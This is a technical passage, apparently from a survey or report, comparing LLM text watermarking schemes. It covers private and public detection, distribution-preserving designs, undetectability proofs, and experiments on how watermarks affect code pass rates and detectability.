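The tests by Luan and colleagues were much less favourable. The signature needs about 1,000 tokens, and at that length the detector caught 97.4% of marked texts. Replacing some of the words with synonyms destroyed the signature, and the detector then failed. The marked model solved 1.4% of the maths problems and none of the programming problems, and a published sample of its prose is close to gibberish.

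These results are hard to reconcile with a proof that the mark doesn't distort the text. Luan and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design. Another watermark that should preserve the model's probabilities also did badly in their tests, scoring 2.4% on the maths problems, so the software or its settings may have caused much of the damage. Whatever the cause, the length requirement rules out checks on short emails and most single functions in a program.

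Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Private Watermark for Large Language Models*, replace the key with two neural networks. The provider keeps one secret and uses it to decide which tokens to favour. The other classifies a whole text as watermarked or not, and the provider can give it to anyone. Liu and colleagues train the second network on random token sequences labelled by the first. This is easy, but they argue that recovering the secret network from the published one is much harder, and their own attempts mostly failed. Duan and colleagues are less confident that the first network would stay secret. The word "private" in the title refers to this secrecy, although the paper also mentions the privacy risk of sending texts to a server.

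On about 500 texts of 200 tokens for each of several models, the published network missed between 0.4% and 4.7% of marked texts and wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of unmarked ones. A detector with the secret network did slightly better. Later tests of the published network found different false-positive rates. Luan and colleagues found 1,748 false positives in a million texts, or 0.17%, whereas Wang and colleagues, who retrained the networks for other models, found between 1% and 4%. With a green list, a school or employer could calculate an approximate rate for its own texts from the threshold, but there is no such formula for a trained network.

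Luan and colleagues also compared speed and fluency. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict.

| Watermark | Perplexity | Time to write a token | Time to check 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10 | 25 ms | – |
| Blinded green list of Luan and colleagues | 6.71 | 31 ms | 62 ms |
| Two networks of Liu and colleagues | 25.46 | 361 ms | 8 ms |
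| Signature of Fairoze and colleagues | 1,885 | 181 ms | 584 ms |

The two networks did better on exact tasks than expected from their perplexity. The watermarked model solved 79.0% of the maths problems and 50.0% of the programming problems, about the same as with VOW. Generating text was slow because the software ran the secret network on the entire vocabulary at every step. Liu and colleagues describe a version that considers only the most likely tokens, which should be faster.

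DHMark, by Fu and colleagues, is designed to make public detection survive editing. Editing can make a signature useless by changing too many of its bits, but it only weakens a green-list watermark. DHMark combines the two. The provider signs a short message, 32 bits long by default, and publishes it in a registry. The software expands the message into many one-bit equations, for example that bits 3, 8 and 20 add up to an odd number. Each token counts as a vote on one equation, and the software favours tokens whose votes agree with the message. Anyone can recompute the votes from public information and test whether they fit a message in the registry. Editing removes or reverses some votes but leaves the rest.

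In tests with 30 prompts per setting, the detector accepted every unedited watermarked text and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, such as cutting, word substitution and copying into another document. It accepted none of the 30 unmarked texts. That sample is too small to establish a low false positive rate, because a detector that wrongly accepts 9% of unmarked texts would still make no errors on 30 of them about one time in 17.

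A positive result from DHMark means that the text contains marked material, not that the provider's model wrote all of it. Fu and colleagues note that a marked passage can still test positive after someone pastes it into another document. If the engineer quoted two long paragraphs from a chatbot and said so, her whole report might test positive.

Public detection protects the privacy of the person who checks a text but reduces that of the person who used the model. The engineer's colleagues, her clients or an opponent in a lawsuit could all test her emails with a public detector, which they can't do when only selected organisations have access. DHMark could also link a text to her account, because 32 bits are enough for about four billion different messages and a provider could give each customer a separate one. Anyone with the registry could then see that an anonymous essay and a signed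 letter came from the same account. Fu and colleagues don't propose this, but a provider that adopted their design would have to rule it out.

### Making the verdict credible

PVMark, by Duan and colleagues, lets a provider prove to a court or the public that it ran its detector honestly. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The provider first publishes a hash of its key, which commits the provider to that key without disclosing it. When the provider checks a text, it counts the green tokens and produces a proof that the committed key gives that count for that text. The court can verify the proof without the key. A provider could not disown a harmful text by switching to a different key, because the proof would no longer match the published hash.

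The proof keeps the key secret and lets others verify the result, but it doesn't hide the text. The provider needs the text to run the test, and anyone verifying the result needs a copy too, because the text is a public input to the proof. The journalist would have to give the leaked report to the provider and then to everyone she wanted to convince. A different proof might hide the text from the people who verify the result, but the provider would still see it.

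Duan and colleagues replaced some of the watermark's calculations with others that are easier to prove, and report that detection, text quality and resistance to editing stayed almost the same. For 2,000 tokens, setting up and producing the proof took about 30 seconds for a green list and about 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, which scores every token with thirty functions. Verification took less than two seconds. These times are acceptable for a lawsuit but would be a burden for a school that checks thousands of essays. VOW's proof takes much less computation because it only has to show that the provider used the right exponent, and the manager's own software does the rest of the calculation.

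Wang and colleagues propose a certified auditor that would read the whole text in the provider's place, but the provider would still see part of it. To get samples for comparison, the auditor sends the text's first 50 tokens to the provider's model and asks for 16 continuations with the watermark and 16 without. In the engineer's report, those tokens could easily contain the product's name and a description of the fault.

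The auditor could keep those tokens private by skipping the samples and relying on the model it has trained to recognise the mark, but detection would be less accurate. For SynthID-Text and another watermark that preserves the model's probabilities, the samples raised F1, a score that combines missed marks and false alarms, by more than 10%. Wang and colleagues also tried using a commercial model to guess the original prompt, which produces samples closer to the text. In a pilot with 50 pairs of texts, this raised the AUROC by 7.7 points to 0.975, but it requires giving the full text to another company.

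The auditor was more accurate on the standard green list, with an AUROC of at least 0.993, than on SynthID-Text, where the AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.957. With one model, the auditor caught 86.5% of the marked texts in a collection of news-like articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the unmarked ones. In a collection of longer writing, it caught 87.5% and wrongly flagged 21.5%. At these rates, 950 unmarked essays would lead to between 66 and 204 false accusations. Each check took about eight seconds, mostly for the provider's model to generate the samples.

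SynthID-Text is harder to recognise without the key because it preserves the model's probabilities on average. A provider that chooses such a watermark to protect the quality of its output therefore also makes its claims harder for an independent auditor to check.

### Open detection and a secure mark

Wide access to a detector can help people remove or forge watermarks. A provider that runs its own detector can choose who uses it, limit the number of checks and look through the submitted texts for signs of abuse. If it publishes the detector, it loses all three controls. With VOW, it can still choose users and limit checks, because it knows who is asking and how much they send, but it can't look through the texts. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between private requests and monitoring for abuse.

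Security is therefore a better argument for restricting access to a detector than for reading what people submit. Anthropic, for example, could in principle offer blinded detection to the selected organisations that can now apply for its preview. It would have to rely on vetting them and limiting their requests, since it could no longer inspect the texts.

Luan and colleagues don't name any provider that has deployed a blinded detector, though one may have. They cite Google's upload portal for SynthID as their example of current practice. VOW, PrivMark, PVMark and DHMark are research prototypes, although the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content encourages privacy-preserving detection.

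The cryptography behind VOW is not the main obstacle. RFC 9497, a public specification, has described the blinding method since 2023, and Privacy Pass, a system that lets people get past websites' security challenges anonymously, already uses it.

The extra time needed to add the watermark may matter more. When Luan and colleagues' software wrote 32 texts at once, as a busy server might, each token took 80 milliseconds, compared with 33 without a watermark and 41 with an ordinary green list. A more restrictive way of choosing tokens reduced this to 60. A provider that watermarks everything by default would add this delay to every text, including the great majority that nobody ever checks.

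VOW also works only with green lists, whereas Google and Anthropic use tournaments. A similar exchange might work for a tournament, whose scores also come from keyed calculations, but Luan and colleagues caution that watermarks with a different structure need their own mechanisms. To adopt this kind of blinding, Google or Anthropic would probably have to replace the scoring functions their models use to generate text. People would still have to send texts with the current watermarks to the existing detectors.

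## When a watermark changes what a model writes

The quality of watermarked text depends on how the software uses the key to pick the model's words, so hiding the text from the key holder doesn't improve it. A green list changes the model's probabilities, which can cause many errors in text that must be exact. Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text's tournament can leave the probabilities unchanged. The proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on conditions that a working system can easily break.

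### What a fixed bias costs

Suppose a model is writing a line of code and gives the correct next token a probability of 0.95. The other 0.05 is split evenly between green and red tokens. The bias δ is 2 and half the vocabulary is green, the settings that Gu, Du and Grundy (2026) use in *SSG*. The software multiplies the weight of every green token by e² ≈ 7.39, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

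If the correct token is red, the total weight of the green alternatives grows from 0.025 to 0.185, and the correct token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.025 + 0.185) = 0.819. If it is green, its own weight grows to 7.02, and its probability rises to 7.02/(7.02 + 0.185 + 0.025) = 0.971. The two colours are equally likely, so the average probability is 0.895. The loss is larger than the gain because a token at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05.

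Over 20 such tokens, the chance of no slip is 0.95²⁰ = 36% without the watermark and 0.895²⁰ = 11% with it.

This calculation assumes that every alternative token is an error, but in real code some are harmless, such as a different variable name. If half of the alternatives of each colour were harmless, the chance of no error would fall from 60% to 34%.

A lower temperature also reduces the damage. Suppose the 0.05 is split evenly between two wrong tokens, one green and one red, and the provider halves the temperature. The correct token's probability rises to 0.9986 before the software adds the bias. The chance of 20 correct tokens is then 97% without the watermark and 94% with it.

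Gu and colleagues pair tokens by rank and put one of each pair on each list. With a random split, when a model has only two plausible tokens, both land on the same list half the time, and the bias then has almost no effect. Pairing makes the watermark easier to detect, but it can increase the distortion. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95 and a single wrong token has the other 0.05, the correct token's probability averages 0.903 with a random split and 0.856 with pairing. In Gu and colleagues' own tests on code, pairing caused no consistent loss of quality.

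### Why keyed randomness can keep the probabilities

Aaronson's rule gives each token a score of r^(1/p), where p is the token's original probability, and picks the token with the highest score. If we treat the r values as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the rule picks each token with probability p.

1. A token with probability p scores below x when its r is below x^p, and the chance of that is x^p.
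2. If this token scores exactly x, it wins when all the others score below x. That chance is the product of their x^p terms. The other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the product is x^(1−p).
3. The probability density of the token's own score at x is the derivative of x^p, which is p·x^(p−1).
4. Multiplying the density by the chance of winning gives p·x^(p−1)·x^(1−p) = p for every x. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives p.

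*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule in another form. The software adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Many papers therefore call it the Gumbel watermark.

The tournament has an equivalent property. In one round, a token that scores 1 beats any opponent that scores 0 and wins half of its ties. Let R be the total probability of the tokens that score 1. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a formula for the round: a token with probability p has probability p(2 − R) afterward if it scores 1 and p(1 − R) if it scores 0. Averaged over keys, R is one half and the token scores 1 half the time, so its average probability after the round is (1.5p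 + 0.5p)/2 = p. Each round uses fresh scores, so the argument holds for any number of rounds.

Matches with more than two competitors break this balance. Dathathri and colleagues offer them as a distorting mode for cases where detection matters more than quality. With three competitors, a token that scores 0 can win only if both opponents also score 0. A likely token therefore loses more probability when it scores 0 than it gains when it scores 1, as with the green list.

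A green list doesn't have to distort the model's distribution either. Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, replace the fixed bias with an exchange of probability between tokens. They pair the most likely green token with the most likely red one, the second with the second, and so on. In each pair, the green token gains an amount equal to the smaller of the two probabilities, and the red one loses the same amount. A token is equally likely to be green or red, so the gains and losses cancel on average.

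The table applies these designs to the token with a probability of 0.95, assuming two alternatives with a probability of 0.025 each. Depending on the design, one alternative is green and the other red, or one scores 1 and the other 0.

| Design | Correct token favoured | Correct token disfavoured | Average | Chance of 20 correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | – | 0.950 | 36% |
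| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.971 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 11% |
| Paired green list | 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 36% |
| One tournament round, two competitors | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.950 | 36% |
| One tournament round, three competitors | 0.974 | 0.903 | 0.939 | 28% |

Watermarks that keep the average at 0.950 are distribution-preserving. Papers also call them distortion-free, unbiased or non-distortionary. With these watermarks, the model still makes mistakes as often as it would without one.

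### Undetectability

A stricter standard comes from Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Imagine a program D that tries to find out whether a model is watermarked. It doesn't have the key, but it can send any prompts it likes, choose each one in the light of earlier answers, and compare the answers with those of the original model. The watermark is undetectable if every D that runs in polynomial time satisfies

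|Pr[D outputs 1 with the original model] − Pr[D outputs 1 with the watermarked model]| ≤ negl(λ).

The security parameter λ sets the length of the key. negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ, so it is practically zero for a long key.

This definition limits how much an undetectable watermark can lower quality. Suppose the original model's code passed its tests 53% of the time and the watermarked model's code 50%. A program could request 10,000 solutions from each model, run the tests and tell the two apart, so an undetectable watermark can't cause such a drop. The survey *SoK* (2024) points out that the same reasoning applies to every quality measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, including measures that compare many answers.

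The guarantee holds only against someone with limited computing power. Christ and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited time could try every possible key and find the watermark, so the marked and unmarked outputs can't be exactly identical. With a 128-bit key, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try. If the provider published the key, anyone could detect the mark, but the text would be as good as before by any measure that doesn't involve the key.

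To meet the standard, Christ and colleagues have the software choose the first tokens of every answer with ordinary randomness, so the opening carries no mark. The software adds up the entropy of these tokens, and once the total reaches λ bits, it uses the whole opening as the seed for the rest. Two answers almost never have the same seed, because an opening with that much entropy almost never repeats. With λ = 128, the opening is about 128 tokens long if every choice is 50/50, and about 1,600 if every choice is 99/1.

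A long seed is also fragile, since changing one word of the opening changes everything the detector computes from it. Cai, Ding and Tao (2025) tested this in *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* with 100 passages from a small Llama model. Paraphrasing reduced the AUROC of Christ and colleagues' method from 0.98 to 0.35, which is worse than chance. Cai and colleagues' method also waits for enough entropy before marking, but its detector looks for the best match between parts of the text and parts of the key sequence, and its AUROC after paraphrasing was 0.91.

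### One key and many answers

The proofs for Aaronson's rule and the tournament average over keys, but a provider typically uses one key for a long time. With Aaronson's rule, a given key and context always produce the same token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95, about 5% of seeds produce a different one. A user whose prompt leads to one of these seeds gets the wrong token, and gets it again after pressing "regenerate". Without a watermark, a second try would usually produce the correct token.

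Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. At the weakest, each token considered alone keeps its probability. At the next, a whole answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. At the strongest, K answers in a sequence must be as independent of each other as unwatermarked answers.

Many uses of language models rely on that independence. Programmers often generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Researchers measure success at this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent tries have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of including a correct solution. If all ten answers are identical, the chance is only 30%, and with two different answers among the ten it is 51%. A single answer succeeds 30% of the time in every case, so a test that asks for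 one answer per problem would not detect the loss.

Majority voting has the same weakness. Some systems ask a model the same question ten times and take the most common answer, which helps only if the errors differ. *SOLO* (2026) tested a fixed-key watermark that preserves the distribution of single answers, and found that majority votes over ten answers were 6.1 percentage points less accurate with the watermark than without it.

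The tournament is less repetitive than Aaronson's rule because it draws its candidates at random. *MirrorMark* (2026) counts this as an advantage of SynthID-Text. The difference is small for a single token. With thirty rounds and a 50/50 choice, the tournament formula implies that two draws with the same seed agree about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary sampling. Over a long answer, though, two responses to the same prompt would typically agree on the first few dozen open choices and then diverge, because once their words differ, their seeds do too.

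Repetition can also occur within an answer. If the same four tokens appear twice, they produce the same seed and tend to lead to the same next token, which can start a loop. SynthID-Text limits this with repeated context masking. It keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used for marking, and when one comes up again, it draws the next token with ordinary randomness.

In most of Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, the software cleared this list after each answer, so the guarantee covered only a single answer. They acknowledge that answers to the same prompt then become less varied. Google uses this level of protection in Gemini. Outside tests such as Desyatirikov's, which look for a watermark in the answers alone, could therefore still detect one.

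Keeping the list for the last K answers extends the guarantee to K answers. With K = 10, the first of ten tries carries a full mark. The second starts from the same context, so the software adds no mark until the answer reaches a context that isn't on the list. The ten answers are as varied as usual, but most of them carry a weaker mark. On a busy service, other people's requests would come between the ten tries, so the provider would need a much longer list or a separate one for each user. A longer list also takes more computation, and if the provider never cleared it, common phrases would eventually stop carrying the mark.

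SOLO chooses contexts so that fewer tokens go unmarked. It marked 68% of token positions, compared with 53% when the contexts were the last four tokens and 36% when they were the last two. On average, majority votes scored within 0.4 points of the unwatermarked model.

Another design stores a long list of random numbers and starts each answer at a random place in it. A prompt can then have at most as many different answers as there are starting places. With 256 starting places, ten answers to the same prompt would include an exact repeat about 16% of the time. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, propose a replacement that allows exponentially more different answers.

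Changing the key for every answer would avoid the problem, but the detector would have to try all the keys. Wu and colleagues show that each additional key adds another chance of a false positive. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of texts with one key would flag 63% with 100 keys. A stricter threshold would restore the 1% rate, but the detector would then miss more marked texts.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no watermark can preserve the distribution exactly over many answers if seeds repeat. With a repeated seed, a watermark that had no effect on the distribution would leave nothing to detect. This result is compatible with Christ and colleagues' proof that an undetectable watermark exists, because their seeds almost never repeat and they promise only that no practical computation can find a difference.

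### Where only one token fits

Distribution-preserving watermarks also leave nothing to detect in a token that the model gives a probability of 1, because every key leads to the same choice. Anthropic makes the same point about Claude's watermark.

Christ and colleagues calculate that, in a simple version of their scheme where each choice is between two options, a marked choice scores higher on average than an unmarked one by ln 2 times its entropy in bits. A 50/50 choice therefore adds about 0.69 to the signal, and one with a certain outcome adds nothing.

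Tokens that the model is certain of still add noise to the detector's score. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, and the model is certain of 900 and has a 50/50 choice for each of the other 100. The watermark adds about 69 points to the score, but the score of an unmarked program has a standard deviation of about 32. The signal is therefore 2.2 standard deviations, well below Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of four. If the detector could leave out the 900 certain tokens, the standard deviation would be 10 and the signal would be 6.9 standard deviations. But the detector has only the finished program, so it has to estimate which tokens were certain. One way is Sander and colleagues' weighting of low-entropy tokens.

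Abdalla and Vershynin express the limit in terms of the most likely token. In their design, the average signal per token is at most one minus that token's probability. With 1% false positives, their proposed test requires at least 37 tokens if the top token always has a probability of 50%, and at least 92,000 if it always has a probability of 99%.

Whether a text can carry an undetectable watermark depends on how much freedom the model had when it wrote that text, not on the model's average entropy. Christ and colleagues construct a model that usually returns an empty answer but occasionally writes a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, yet almost none of its answers can carry an undetectable mark. A coding assistant that usually gives a standard one-line fix and sometimes writes a long program would behave similarly.

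They also prove that an undetectable watermark has to leave low-entropy answers unmarked. Suppose a prompt has about 1,000 equally likely answers, which is 10 bits of entropy. Someone could send the prompt many thousands of times, count how often each answer appears and compare the counts with the original model's. A watermark would show up as a difference.

Watermarking precise text tends to reduce either its quality or the watermark's detectability, depending on the design. A green-list watermark can add a signal where the next token is nearly certain, but only by making the model choose a different token more often. A distribution-preserving watermark keeps the token probabilities the same, so it gets almost no signal there. *Mark My Words* (2023) found this trade-off on programming problems, where the most efficient scheme that kept the pass rate intact marked only 28% of programs.

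Real programs also contain comments, names and formatting, where the model has more freedom, so a long file may still carry a detectable watermark, though a short function often won't. If the engineer's manager wants to know whether a chatbot wrote her code, he probably won't learn much from a watermark that doesn't harm the code.

### What a proof leaves open

A distribution-preserving watermark preserves the probabilities it receives, and these already depend on the provider's settings. Dathathri and colleagues define the model's distribution as the one left after the software applies the temperature and cuts off unlikely tokens. A provider could raise the temperature to make its watermark easier to detect. The proof that the watermark preserves the distribution would still hold, but the code would be much worse. In the example with two wrong tokens, raising the temperature from 0.5 to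 1 lowers the chance of 20 correct tokens from 97% to 36%.

Users also can't check which version of a method a provider runs. The number of competitors in each match determines whether the tournament distorts single tokens, and the length of the masking list determines how many answers the guarantee covers. Anthropic's explanation of Claude's watermark includes neither figure.

The proofs also describe an ideal program. Christ and colleagues ignore rounding errors, for example, and all the proofs assume that the key produces numbers that behave like random ones. A programming mistake can break either assumption. When students in a UC San Diego course implemented the Gumbel watermark for DNA sequences, only about half the groups got both the watermark and its detection score right. The most common error was in the score, which would affect detection but not the text. A similar mistake in the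 code that picks tokens could damage every answer.

Large providers have more experience than students, but their systems are more complicated. Many use speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, and the watermark has to work with both. Dathathri and colleagues designed two versions for this, one that keeps the watermark strong but may slow the model down, and one that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. Settings can also interfere with the watermark, and Anthropic warns that some older Claude models may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the temperature or the cut-off for unlikely tokens.

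A fault in the software or its settings may also explain why Fairoze and colleagues' signature watermark did so badly in Luan and colleagues' tests despite its proof. Finding such a fault requires running the finished system on the same tasks with and without the watermark and counting the errors.

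## Experiments on computer code

Code is a good test of whether a watermark damages exact output, because a computer can check the result. A loop that ends at n instead of n + 1 can make a program return wrong answers, and one missing bracket can stop it from running, whereas a weather report is no worse with "overcast" than with "grey". Programmers look for such errors with unit tests, which call a function with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Researchers can therefore have a model write the same functions with and without a watermark and compare how many pass.

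Unit tests apply the same standard to every watermark, though they don't measure whether code is readable, fast or secure. A program can also pass them and still fail on an untested input.

### Benchmarks and pass rates

Most of the experiments use two public sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval has 164 problems, in which the model is given the first lines of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. MBPP has 974 problems, mostly short utility functions such as one that identifies non-prime numbers. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reports average lengths of 180 tokens for HumanEval and 80 for MBPP, including the descriptions. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are extended versions with more tests.

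Watermarks are hard to detect in short programs. If a function has 80 tokens and half the vocabulary is green, a detector with a threshold of z = 4 flags it only if at least 58 tokens, nearly three quarters, are green.

The usual measure of quality is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs works. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

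where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Suppose three out of ten programs pass. Pass@1 is then 30%, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 53%. Researchers average these figures over all problems.

HumanEval has too few problems to show small losses in quality. If a model writes one program per problem and half of them pass, the standard error of its score is about 4 percentage points. To detect a drop from 50% to 49%, a researcher could need about 20,000 programs with the watermark and as many without it.

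### Green lists and SWEET

In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four watermarks on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model they had first trained further on coding examples. One of the two green lists, SWEET, does not bias low-entropy tokens. EXP-edit preserves the model's probabilities, and SWaRL is their own method. They set the temperature to 0.2 and gave both green lists a bias of δ = 3, with a quarter of the vocabulary green. Pass rates are percentages.

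| Watermark | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@10 | HumanEval AUROC | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@10 | MBPP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.23 | 69.28 | – | 52.52 | 71.95 | – |
| Green list | 30.82 | 51.07 | 0.771 | 25.54 | 52.16 | 0.890 |
| SWEET | 42.01 | 58.49 | 0.798 | 35.49 | 56.00 | 0.898 |
| EXP-edit | 55.00 | 69.09 | 0.486 | 52.05 | 70.97 | 0.598 |
| SWaRL | 58.22 | 78.64 | 0.725 | 53.40 | 70.97 | 0.908 |

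The ordinary green list reduced the number of working programs by 44% on HumanEval and by just over half on MBPP. Allowing ten attempts recovered only part of the loss, and pass@10 fell by 18 points on HumanEval and 20 on MBPP. The mark was still hard to detect. Detection had an AUROC of 0.771, which means that a threshold with 1% false positives catches about one marked program in ten if the scores of marked and unmarked programs follow bell curves of equal width.

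These losses are unusually large, and the settings may explain why. A low temperature protects code from a green list only if the software applies the temperature before it adds the bias. If the software adds the bias first, it divides the bias by the temperature too, so at a temperature of 0.2 a bias of 3 acts like a bias of 15. When the most likely token is red, the model then usually picks a green token instead if one had more than about a twentieth of the red token's original probability. With the temperature applied first, the bias would change the choice only between tokens with similar probabilities. The size of the losses suggests that Javidnia and colleagues' software added the bias first.

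Gu and colleagues found smaller losses with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green. They averaged five runs with each of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3-8B. With Qwen, the green list lowered pass@1 from 31.8% to 26.2% on HumanEval and from 42.3% to 38.4% on MBPP. With Llama, pass@1 fell from 34.1% to 27.4% on HumanEval and from 56.3% to 51.9% on MBPP.

Even averages over five runs are imprecise. Gu and colleagues also tested EWD, which gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection but generates text in the same way as the ordinary green-list method, so the two pass rates should match. But with Llama on HumanEval, pass@1 was 34.1% for EWD and 27.4% for the ordinary method. That gap is as large as the apparent loss from the watermark in the same experiment. In the other three comparisons, the two methods were within a point of each other.

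At a threshold for 1% false positives, the detector flagged 13.4% of Llama's HumanEval programs with a green-list watermark. Gu and colleagues report that it flagged 8.5% of Llama's unmarked programs at the same threshold, so the watermark added very little. Their refinement, which pairs tokens by rank, raised detection on Llama's MBPP programs from 21.1% to 85.5% and left pass@1 almost unchanged, but it raised detection on Llama's HumanEval programs by less than one percentage point.

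*Who Wrote This Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SWEET, a watermarking method designed to avoid damaging code. For each token, SWEET applies the green list only if the entropy of the next-token distribution is above a threshold. The detector also skips low-entropy tokens, so they don't add noise to the score.

SWEET reduces the losses but doesn't eliminate them. In *MATRIX*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with StarCoder, an older open model. The pass rate fell from 35.98% to 33.54% on HumanEval and from 50.40% to 42.80% on MBPP. They report losses of 2.44% and 7.60%, but these are percentage points, equal to 7% and 15% of the programs that worked without the watermark. The HumanEval loss was four problems and could be due to chance. The losses with SWEET were between 2 and 6 points in Gu and colleagues' tests, and 13 points on HumanEval and 17 on MBPP in Javidnia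 and colleagues' tests.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to where a change is safe. It may be high because several tokens would work, as with the name of a new variable, or because the model can't reliably predict the right token, as with the last value of a loop. SWEET applies its bias in both cases. Nie and colleagues add that SWEET evaluates one token at a time, so a choice that seems harmless can conflict with a distant part of the program.

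SWEET's watermark is also awkward to detect, because the detector has to run the language model on the finished program to find out which tokens to skip. The tokens' entropies depend on the prompt, which someone checking a program normally doesn't have, and sending it would reveal even more to the operator. When Gu and colleagues used a generic prompt instead of the original, detection of Llama's SWEET-marked MBPP programs fell from 74% to 42% at the threshold for 1% false positives. Detection hardly changed with the other three combinations of model and problem set.

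### Watermarks that preserve the probabilities

EXP-edit starts each answer at a random place in a stored list of random numbers. In Javidnia and colleagues' tests, it changed pass@1 by less than half a point on all four problem sets and pass@10 by at most 1.3 points. These small changes are expected from the proofs, and the one in pass@10 suggests that the random starting places kept the answers varied.

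The watermark was close to undetectable, with AUROCs between 0.486 and 0.598. Detection was slow, at 0.588 seconds per token, or about two minutes for a 200-token function. A temperature of 0.2 is a hard test for this kind of watermark because it removes most of the randomness that carries the signal.

In *Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), SynthID-Text did better at higher temperatures. The paper is mainly about defeating code watermarks, but it includes measurements on unaltered code. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of SynthID-Text that preserves the probabilities, with thirty tournament rounds and two competitors per match, at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.25. With DeepSeek-Coder-33B, it reached an AUROC of 0.9 at temperature 1.25, and pass@1 fell by less than 2%.

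That is much better than any green list result in the tests above, but single functions are still hard to check. On the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to catching about 30% of marked programs at a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC by comparing marked programs with the theoretical distribution of unmarked scores. Real unmarked code can be more repetitive than the theory assumes, so the detector might distinguish it less well from marked code.

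The result also came at the highest temperature they tried, and a high temperature can make code worse by itself.

Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta, measured this trade-off in a different setting. They gave a model a finished program and had it write a watermarked version. This method can mark existing code, whether or not a language model wrote it. They started from the correct solutions to the HumanEval and MBPP problems, so any failure came from the rewriting. In one example, the model kept the logic of a prime-number function but changed the variable names "number", "divisor" and "verdict" to "n", "i" and "result".

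The table gives Fernandez and colleagues' results for Aaronson's rule with four sizes of Llama model. "Pass" is the share of rewritten programs that still worked. "Caught" is the share of those that the detector flagged at a threshold set for one false positive in 1,000. They prefer to count only working programs because broken ones often end in repeated text, which inflates the detection rate.

| Model | Pass, temp. 1.0 | Caught, temp. 1.0 | Pass, temp. 1.2 | Caught, temp. 1.2 | Pass, temp. 1.4 | Caught, temp. 1.4 |
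|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 59% | 1% | 44% | 7% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama 3B | 81% | 1% | 73% | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama 8B | 92% | 3% | 89% | 11% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama 70B | 92% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Raising the temperature of the 8B model from 1.0 to 1.4 increased detection from 3% to 29%, but the share of working programs fell from 92% to 71%. The 70B model wrote correct code at every temperature, and the detector flagged almost none of it. Larger models tend to assign most of the probability to a single next token, which limits how much the watermark can affect the choice.

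Fernandez and colleagues also compared several watermarks on the 8B model. Aaronson's rule gave the best combination of working code and detection. SynthID-Text did well at moderate temperatures but broke down at higher ones. The pass rates of the green list and SWEET fell most steeply as the mark got stronger. No method achieved both a high pass rate and a high detection rate.

If the pattern holds for commercial models, which are generally more capable than these, a probability-preserving watermark would do little harm to their code but would rarely be detectable in a single function. The rewriting test probably overstates the difficulty of detection, because a model rewriting a correct program has less freedom than one starting from a description, and the threshold of one in 1,000 is strict for programs of about 100 tokens.

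### Watermarks designed for code

Some newer methods use the structure of programs to decide where a mark can go. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) combines a green list with the grammar of the programming language. Before each token, a parser reads the program so far and works out which tokens the language allows next. The software adds the bias only to green tokens that are allowed, so a green full stop gets no boost where it would be a syntax error. Names and values get twice the bias of keywords and punctuation, because a programmer can usually choose them more freely. The detector also gives them twice the weight.

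This avoids promoting syntax errors, but a token can be grammatical and still wrong. For example, the grammar allows a loop to end at either n or n + 1.

To compare watermarks fairly, Yu and colleagues varied the strength of each one and plotted detection, measured by F1 at 1% false positives, against pass@1. A curve is more informative than a single setting, at which a watermark can look good on one measure but do badly on the other. Each method's score is the average height of its curve over the range of pass rates that all the methods covered.

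The grammar-guided method scored highest in every comparison, on Python, Java and Go. With models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, it led the next best method by between 0.006 and 0.067. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at a temperature of 0.1, for example, it scored 0.811, compared with 0.805 for the next best method and 0.745 for an ordinary green list. It slowed the model by 14%, compared with 5% for the green list, mostly because of the parser.

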